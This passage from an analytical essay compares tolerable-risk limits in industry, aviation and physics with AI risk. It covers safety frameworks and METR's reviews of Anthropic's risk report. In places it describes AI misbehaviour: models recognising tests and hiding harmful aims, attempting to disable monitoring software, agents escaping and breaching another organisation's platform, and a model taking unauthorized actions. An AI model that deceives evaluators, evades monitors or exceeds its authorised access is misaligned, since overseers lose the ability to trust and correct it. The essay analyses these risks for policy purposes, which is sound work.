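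These bans don't lead to paralysis, because each forbids a specific activity, not every act that might cause harm. But potters had other glazes and industry had other chemicals, so the bans don't show whether HSE would prohibit something uniquely valuable.

When the likelihood of a hazard is highly uncertain, HSE's procedure is to assume that the event will happen and concentrate on the consequences. This is a sensible way to decide whether a factory needs thicker walls or an evacuation plan. But if we applied it to extinction, we would have to refuse any activity that might conceivably cause extinction, which brings back the problems of maximin.

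### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk doesn't restrict how many people may die at once, so HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards the risk of an accident at a single major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE based this limit on a decision about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, which has several hazardous industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to local people, and after some improvements ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the limit for transporting dangerous substances, but HSE warns that it may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

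Safety analysts apply the same idea to accidents of other sizes with an FN curve, a graph of how often accidents that kill *N* or more people are expected to happen. Imagine a chemical plant where we expect a fire that kills 10 people once in 2,000 years, an explosion that kills 50 once in 10,000 years, and a toxic leak that kills 500 once in 100,000 years. Over 10,000 years, that is an average of five fires, one explosion and 0.1 leaks. Adding up these numbers, starting with the deadliest accident, gives the plant's FN curve, which we can compare with two possible limits.

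| Deaths in one accident | Plant's accidents per 10,000 years | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 6.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 50 or more | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 500 or more | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

HSE's published limit fixes only the middle row. The limits in the other rows depend on the slope of the line we draw through that point, on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if the slope is −1, and a hundred times rarer if it is −2. Our plant meets the limits with a slope of −1 but fails with a slope of −2 because of the toxic leak.

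A slope of −1 gives every death equal weight. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, and so does one that kills 500 people once in 50,000 years. A steeper slope suits people who think one accident with 500 deaths is worse than ten with 50 deaths each. It also allows small accidents to happen more often, as the top row shows. HSE used −1 in its guidance on chemical sites and noted that researchers had recently questioned building extra aversion to large accidents into the formula.

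The starting point is also open to dispute. ONR sets its limit for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people, including deaths from radiation exposure many years later, at 1 in 100,000 a year. A line with a slope of −1 through HSE's figure would allow such accidents at 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times as often.

HSE has not always enforced its limit on large accidents. When it issued the guidance on chemical sites, its policy was not to require improvements where the only problem was the number of people who might die in a single accident. Instead, it asked companies to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and hoped they would replace old plants with safer ones. So the limit most relevant to catastrophes was weaker in practice than the one that protects individuals.

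### One in a billion per flight-hour

The American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks much stricter than any of these, but it applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. Regulators began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to faults in aircraft systems. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 types of potentially catastrophic failure and divided the total equally among them:

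(1 in 1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

This is an example of a limit on combined risk. The regulators decided how much risk to allow from all the failures together and gave each failure a share. As at Canvey Island, though, they based the total on what the industry had already achieved.

An hourly limit also allows more annual risk the more hours a system runs. Under the aviation limit, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year has at most a 1 in 10 million chance per year of dying from any one type of failure. A system that runs all year operates for 8,760 hours, so the same limit would allow an annual risk of about 1 in 114,000. Anyone who applies the aviation limit to another technology has to specify what replaces the flight-hour and whether the limit covers one type of failure or all of them.

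### Extending the limits to eight billion deaths

None of these regulators set out to limit the risk of human extinction, but we can calculate what their figures would imply. For large accidents, the line through HSE's limit is

*F*(*N*) = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*)^*a*,

where *F* is the highest annual frequency allowed for accidents that kill *N* or more people, and *a* is 1 or 2 depending on the slope. The table applies this formula, and the limits designed for individuals and aircraft, to a single event that kills all eight billion people.

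| Limit | Highest annual probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Aviation limit for one type of failure, running all year | 1 in 114,000 | 70,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| HSE's 50-death limit, slope −1 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| HSE's 50-death limit, slope −2 | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

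The individual limit is clearly inadequate for an extinction risk that everyone on Earth shares, which it was never meant to cover. It would allow 800,000 expected deaths a year and, if the danger continued for a century, about a 1% chance of extinction. The limit works for a chemical plant because only a few people live close enough to face the maximum risk.

The bottom two rows are weak evidence that almost any risk of extinction is intolerable, because we got them by starting from one decision about an industrial area in Essex and multiplying the number of deaths by 160 million. HSE doubts that its limit applies even to dams and stadiums. The choice between the two slopes also changes the answer by a factor of 160 million, and nobody chose either slope with extinction in mind. An intermediate slope of −1.5 would give about 10⁻¹⁶.

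Under a straight-line limit, extinction also differs from an ordinary accident only in the number of deaths. If Parfit was right that killing the last 1% of humanity is far worse than killing the first 99%, the limit should drop sharply at extinction.

In another respect, the extended limit is too strict. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is 8,000 times more often than the line with a slope of −1 allows. Suppose we could build a system that deflected all of them but had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing extinction itself. The limit would forbid this system, even though it would cut the total risk from asteroids and the system itself by nine-tenths. HSE similarly noted that electricity saves more people than it kills. A limit for extinction would have to take such reductions in risk into account.

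The comparison does show that a limit on each person's risk can't replace a limit on the size of the disaster. Even with a slope of −1, which includes no special aversion to large accidents, the limit on the risk of killing everyone is 80 million times lower than the individual limit. Whether anyone could demonstrate that a system meets such a low limit is a separate question.

### Criticisms of fixed limits

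Fixed limits can waste money. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1.1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident. Reducing the risk to the limit of 1 in 10,000 would prevent 0.01 deaths a year. If this cost £1 million a year, the company would spend £100 million per death prevented, a hundred times HSE's benchmark, and the same money might save many more people elsewhere. Defenders of fixed limits can reply that the neighbours have a right to protection even when it is expensive. That reply is stronger when the risk is far above the limit than when it is slightly above, because a small excess may be less than the error in the estimate.

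Costs also affect where regulators set the limit. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would have more than a 10 in a million chance of dying each year. For the public in general, a risk becomes unacceptable only at 100 in a million a year. HSE says it is stricter about new housing because refusing permission to build is relatively cheap, whereas improving safety for existing residents can be very expensive. This is a reasonable policy, but it means that someone weighed costs and benefits before fixing the limit. The same is true of limits based on what an industry has already achieved, since regulators chose figures that would allow useful industries to continue.

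A different complaint is that the whole system makes regulators and companies too cautious. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the report of a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, argues that both groups concentrate on reducing risk at each site and often neglect cost, delay and national priorities. If excessive precautions delay a nuclear power station, the country may burn more fossil fuel, which also harms people.

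The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) gives the example of an ONR target under which a nuclear site was to expose a member of the public to no more than 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The government argues that such a low target leads to expensive improvements with no benefit to health.

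This criticism is mostly about how regulators treat very small risks, so it does little to undermine the upper limits. The government is keeping the three-region framework and the legal limits on radiation doses, and HSE said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles. ONR (2026) proposed in July raising the 0.02 figure to 0.1 and having inspectors stop asking for improvements below that level. At the time, ONR was still waiting for an expert panel's findings on tolerable risk, which the government had expected by June.

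Other parts of the reform would give benefits a larger role. The UK government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and to let ONR consider economic growth, climate change and national security in its decisions. ONR would then find it harder to tell the operator of a valuable plant that the benefits are irrelevant, even if the numerical limit stays the same.

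*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* also recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In 1988 HSE said that the final judgement belonged to the people who bear the risk and not to experts alone. An elected government can claim to represent those people better than a regulator can. But this government also wants to build nuclear power stations quickly, so it has a reason to set the limit too high, as a company does when it judges the risk of its own product.

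## Whether a very low risk limit can be shown to be met

Once a limit on the risk of extinction is set, someone has to determine whether a project meets it, with no record of past extinctions to check against. Physicists faced this problem with the atomic bomb and again with particle colliders, and both times they had to rely mainly on theory and indirect evidence.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy this released would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, so the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon concluded that this wouldn't happen. But the worry came up again before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945.

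Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the detailed calculation in a 1946 report. Hot air radiates energy away, so the fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation removes it. They found that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature. Yet in the report's last sentence, which Häggström quotes, they acknowledged that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable", even though several bombs had already exploded.

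In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. By her often-repeated account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. If her account is accurate, Compton's figure was an early example of a hard limit on the risk of extinction.

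There are good reasons to doubt the story. Buck published it 17 years after the events, and Bethe later denied that ignition had ever been a real possibility. The surviving calculation compares energy gains with losses and doesn't produce a probability. Compton may have offered three in a million as a rough figure to express confidence, and Buck may have mistaken it for a calculated result. Even if the story is true, the limit wasn't especially strict. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to almost 7,000 expected deaths.

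### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start a machine that would smash heavy nuclei together at almost the speed of light. After some alarm in the press, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the ways the machine might destroy the world. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three. The collisions might create a black hole, or tip empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light. They might also produce a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that could convert every nucleus it touched until the whole planet had changed.

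The main evidence against all three was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, many of them at higher energies, and the Moon has survived them. This argument has a gap, because debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon moves very fast, while a head-on collision in a machine could leave debris slow enough to react with ordinary matter. A second group of physicists closed the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets these collisions made would eventually end up in new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see the explosions. From the number of exploding stars, the group calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The Brookhaven reviewers also had theoretical reasons for ruling out a disaster.

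The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that these bounds were too weak for a risk to everyone. A bound of 2 in a billion a year comes to 2 in 100 million over ten years, or up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious bound meant up to 60,000. Kent calculated that the risk should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to be consistent with official policy on radiation, even if future generations are not counted. The bound of 2 in a billion a year is about two million times higher.

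These are upper bounds, not estimates, so Kent hadn't shown that anybody would die. His stronger criticism is that nobody had decided what risk was acceptable before calculating the bounds. Physicists who want to run an experiment will be tempted to find whatever number they reach reassuring, just as a company is tempted to accept the risk of a product it has already built. But it is unclear whether any argument could be reliable enough to establish a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, as Kent's own standard requires.

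### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. To get the probability we care about, we have to include the possibility of a mistake:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if sound)·*P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if flawed)·*P*(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Then the probability of disaster is

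10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

| Risk according to the report | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
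| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The third row uses a real figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). For practical purposes this is no more reassuring than one in a billion, because the chance of a mistake is far larger than either.

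A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. The strangelet calculation had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. In 1954, Los Alamos designers overlooked a reaction in one of a hydrogen bomb's ingredients, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

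The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider, which had by then been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such collisions are safe, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw hadn't concealed a danger. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often a flawed safety argument has a true conclusion, and someone who wants to run a dangerous experiment can't simply assume that theirs would.

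The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The safety case for the LHC had three layers. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays long ago, and it has survived. If both claims are wrong, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

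If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when both fail, the overall risk is back to about 1 in a billion. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake common to both, such as a misunderstanding of gravity, would alone raise the risk to 1 in 10 million.

Ord and colleagues found even the layered case insufficient. If we were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the case were only 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster if there were a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had given a good reason to believe it was that low, and they wanted specialists from outside physics to examine the question.

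Ord and colleagues say their reasoning would not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil or crossing the street, because the tiny chances of causing and preventing a disaster roughly cancel out. They also apply their formula to their own argument: even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and we should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would become about one in 10 million.

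### What testing can show

AI developers don't have a theory of their systems nearly as good as physicists' theory of black holes, so they rely more on tests. If trials are independent and each has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

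| Trials without a failure | What they support, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | Below 1 in a billion |

Aircraft engineers can't show through flight testing alone that they meet their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, because one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years. Instead, they combine tests of individual parts with knowledge of how the parts work together.

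Nobody can test directly for extinction, because no more trials could follow a failure. We can also learn little from past releases. If 35 AI models had been released without ending the world, we could conclude from the rule only that the risk per release was below about 8%, and even that would be too optimistic because of Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors.

Developers therefore test for something less serious, such as whether a model tries to disable the software that monitors it. If it never does so in 30,000 trials, this supports a rate below 1 in 10,000. But if customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still make up to 100 attempts in that time. We would also need to know how often an attempt succeeds and how often success leads to catastrophe.

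The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. Häggström objects that no finite number of tests can cover all the situations a model will meet, and that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release in 2023. For the same reason, Collman, Rogero and Brewer warn in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails to design a virus in a test may later succeed for a user with better instructions or extra training data.

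A more basic problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful aims and can always tell when developers are testing it. Such a model would pass every test, so a pass gives us no reason to lower the 5%, however many tests we run. This is again the chance that the argument is flawed. Developers would need a different kind of evidence, perhaps from examining the model's internal workings or showing that it lacks the ability to deceive them.

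Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safe or just taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, adds that even the risk over the next few months is hard to bound with confidence, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

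### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. One part deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. According to a blog post on the assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

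Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses several layers of argument, much as the case for the LHC did. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment it hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophes misalignment might cause. It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately set up training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

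If each of these four lines of evidence had a 20% chance of missing a severe problem, and they were independent, all four would miss it 0.16% of the time. If they all failed together because the model was good at hiding its aims, the figure would be 20%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger.

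In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

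If a smoke alarm is silent and we don't know whether it works, we may still be right that there is no fire, but our reason is that the stove is off, not that the alarm is silent. METR's position on Anthropic is similar, and its reason for reassurance will no longer hold as models become more capable.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but asked for no redactions. METR had more access when it reviewed a different risk, that AI might take over research and development and speed it up dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to the blog post on Anthropic's assessment,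 the company's best tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's previous report. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the report didn't show this. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view mainly on other evidence, including its own tests.

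Showing that a hard limit is met requires more than a best guess that the risk is low. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a careful reviewer has to be able to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, and METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods could distinguish a low risk from a higher one. This doesn't suggest that Anthropic's models were about to cause a catastrophe.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence can't settle whether a risk is above or below the limit, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the seals might fail in cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe. They couldn't, so the launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died.

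*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this case with AI. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, and people who worry about superintelligence have none either, so both have to rely on rough expert judgement. If critics had to prove that an AI system exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000, they would nearly always fail, even if the true risk were 1 in 100. Critics also have less money than the developer and less access to the system.

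Häggström therefore wants developers to show before release that the risk is small. Collman and colleagues ask them to publish a numerical estimate of the risk that remains after all precautions, even if it is partly a guess, so that others can criticize it.

One objection to a very low risk limit is that it amounts to a ban if nobody can show they have met it. The table shows how reliable a safety argument would have to be to meet various limits, assuming the risk is negligible if the argument is sound.

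| Limit | Highest chance of a flaw, if the risk would then be 1 in 1,000 | Highest chance of a flaw, if the risk would then be 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

No new technology could realistically be shown to meet the limit in the bottom row. A limit of one in a billion for AI, let alone Kent's 10⁻¹⁵, is in effect a ban, and anyone who proposes one should say so. The limit in the top row is more realistic. A program that reads X-rays meets it easily, even if the developer has made mistakes. A more capable general-purpose model might meet it if there were strong, independent evidence that it couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan.

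The objection is largely correct at present for a system far more capable than humans. Developers can't argue that such a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and if their argument about its aims is flawed, the risk might be much higher than 1 in 10. The limit would therefore ban the system, but only until someone found better evidence, which developers are in the best position to look for. If they can't tell whether its chance of killing everyone is 1 in 20 or 1 in a million, it is hard to see why everyone else should let them act as if the lower figure were right.

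A developer may still argue that people will die if its system is delayed, or that the system would lower the total risk of extinction. Either could be a good reason to go ahead, but each claim needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that the system is safe, because the developer's arguments for it may be flawed too.

Critics could also abuse the rule, because they can always think of another way for an argument to fail. To prevent this, regulators would have to say in advance what evidence would be enough, and someone other than the developer or its opponents would have to judge that evidence. That judge would need more independence than METR had in October, when the company under review could have stopped it from publishing.

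## How AI companies, codes and laws define unacceptable risk

Governments and most of the leading AI companies have published rules for risks they consider unacceptable. Nearly all the rules use words such as "intolerable" or "catastrophic", from which readers can learn little about what anyone would do. It is more useful to ask which harm a rule covers, and whether its limit is a probability or a capability that an AI system must not reach without safeguards. The other useful questions are what has to happen when a system crosses the limit, and whether large benefits or a competitor's behaviour can loosen it.

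### Public rules

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments make no exception for a model's benefits or for what rivals do. But each company chooses its own thresholds, which may be probabilities, capabilities or something else, so it can keep the promise by choosing thresholds that none of its models will ever reach.

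The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar rule in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. When a system presents unacceptable risks, such as when "catastrophic risks are present", NIST says development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so the instruction to stop applies only when the developer itself judges the risk unacceptable. Without that discretion, a literal reading of the rule would stop any project with any chance of catastrophe.

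The EU's AI Act is binding, but "unacceptable risk" has a different meaning there. The term usually refers to a class of uses that the Act prohibits, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The Act sets no probability for this class and instead forbids specific activities, as Britain's bans on particular chemicals do. It has a few exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition to look for kidnapping victims, although the Act otherwise bans most police use of it in public places.

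A separate part of the Act covers the danger that a general-purpose model might cause a global catastrophe. It requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how they can do this. Every company that signs the code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company must define measurable levels of risk based on what its models can do, and it may add estimates of probability. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and safeguards.

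Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if it can complete 60% of the steps in making a deadly virus. Its new model completes 45% in tests, but better prompting after release raised earlier models' scores by up to 20 percentage points. If the company adds a 20-point safety margin, it has to treat the model as if it had scored 65%, which is over the limit.

Under the code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable may not go ahead until it has made the risk acceptable, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. This rule has no exception for a model's benefits or for competition from a less careful rival, which makes it the strictest of these texts on paper. Its weakness is that the company proposes the limit and the margin, although EU officials can challenge them. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

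| Text | What it covers | Type of limit | What must happen | Can benefits or rivals loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks | Each company chooses | No development or deployment | No exception, but companies set their own thresholds |
| NIST framework | Catastrophic and other severe harms | Each organisation chooses | Stop until the risk is manageable | Each organisation decides what it tolerates |
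| AI Act's banned uses | Listed uses, such as social scoring | A prohibited activity | The use is illegal | Only through listed exceptions |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, plus others a company identifies | Mainly capabilities | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable | No exception, but companies propose the limits |

California instead holds large developers to their own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that the state's SB 53 law requires these companies to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much from customers every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. What counts as a violation is also legally unclear. A company that makes vague promises is harder to fine than one that makes precise ones, so the law could discourage companies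 from setting firm limits.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a British research organisation that studies AI policy. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

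Even under this commitment, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. It could also rewrite the policy at any time, and did so in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

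The harms covered by Anthropic's policy include "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but the policy defines its limits by what AI can do. The first limit covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could stand in for the few hundred experts able to design new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The third covers widely trusted AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. The fourth covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress.

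When a model crosses one of these thresholds, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow, but Anthropic doesn't say how improbable the harm has to be. Whether Anthropic promises to delay its own work depends mostly on its competitors. The first two rows of the table apply only to models that have passed the threshold for automating research.

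| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with similar models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
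| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The bottom row is probably the most dangerous case, since both companies have reasons to hurry. Anthropic has said it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it hasn't promised to pause. It may well mean this, but no outsider could say it had broken its word if it considered a pause and decided against one.

Anthropic also openly weighs benefits against risks. Its policy aims, among other things, to make sure that the benefits of its models to the world exceed their costs, and every risk report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy includes some promises to delay, but this is still ordinary weighing, which none of the three rules behind "unacceptable whatever the benefit" uses.

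Anthropic's defence is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, and a promise that no company would keep under pressure may be worth less than an honest account of what it will do. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It could have kept the firm commitment and made an exception for that situation alone, which is roughly what it had before.

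A company can also stop when its policy doesn't require it to. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The pause is a real sacrifice for a company that has just sold shares to the public, but Anthropic chose when to begin it and can choose when to end it.

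### OpenAI's critical threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The limits are again based on capabilities, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

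OpenAI may relax these requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the rival has done this, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than a bare exception for competition, but the least careful developer would still determine how far everyone else could lower their safeguards.

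In 2026 a model reached the Critical level for the first time. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a model called Astra had done so. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and began rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for its release.

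The threshold therefore determined when OpenAI had to add protection, but it didn't make Astra's risk unacceptable regardless of the benefit. OpenAI's decision to rewrite the framework just as a model reached its highest level will make critics suspicious. OpenAI said most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The framework may have been out of date, and OpenAI may also have had an interest in making the new one easier to meet.

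A capability threshold also fails if the developer misjudges the capability. In the July incident, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into another organisation's platform, the company wasn't monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which is a more concrete commitment than most in these policies. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

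In September OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay suggests that OpenAI has an internal standard it will enforce even when that means postponing a release. The public can't easily tell how high that standard is, or whether it will be the same for the next model.

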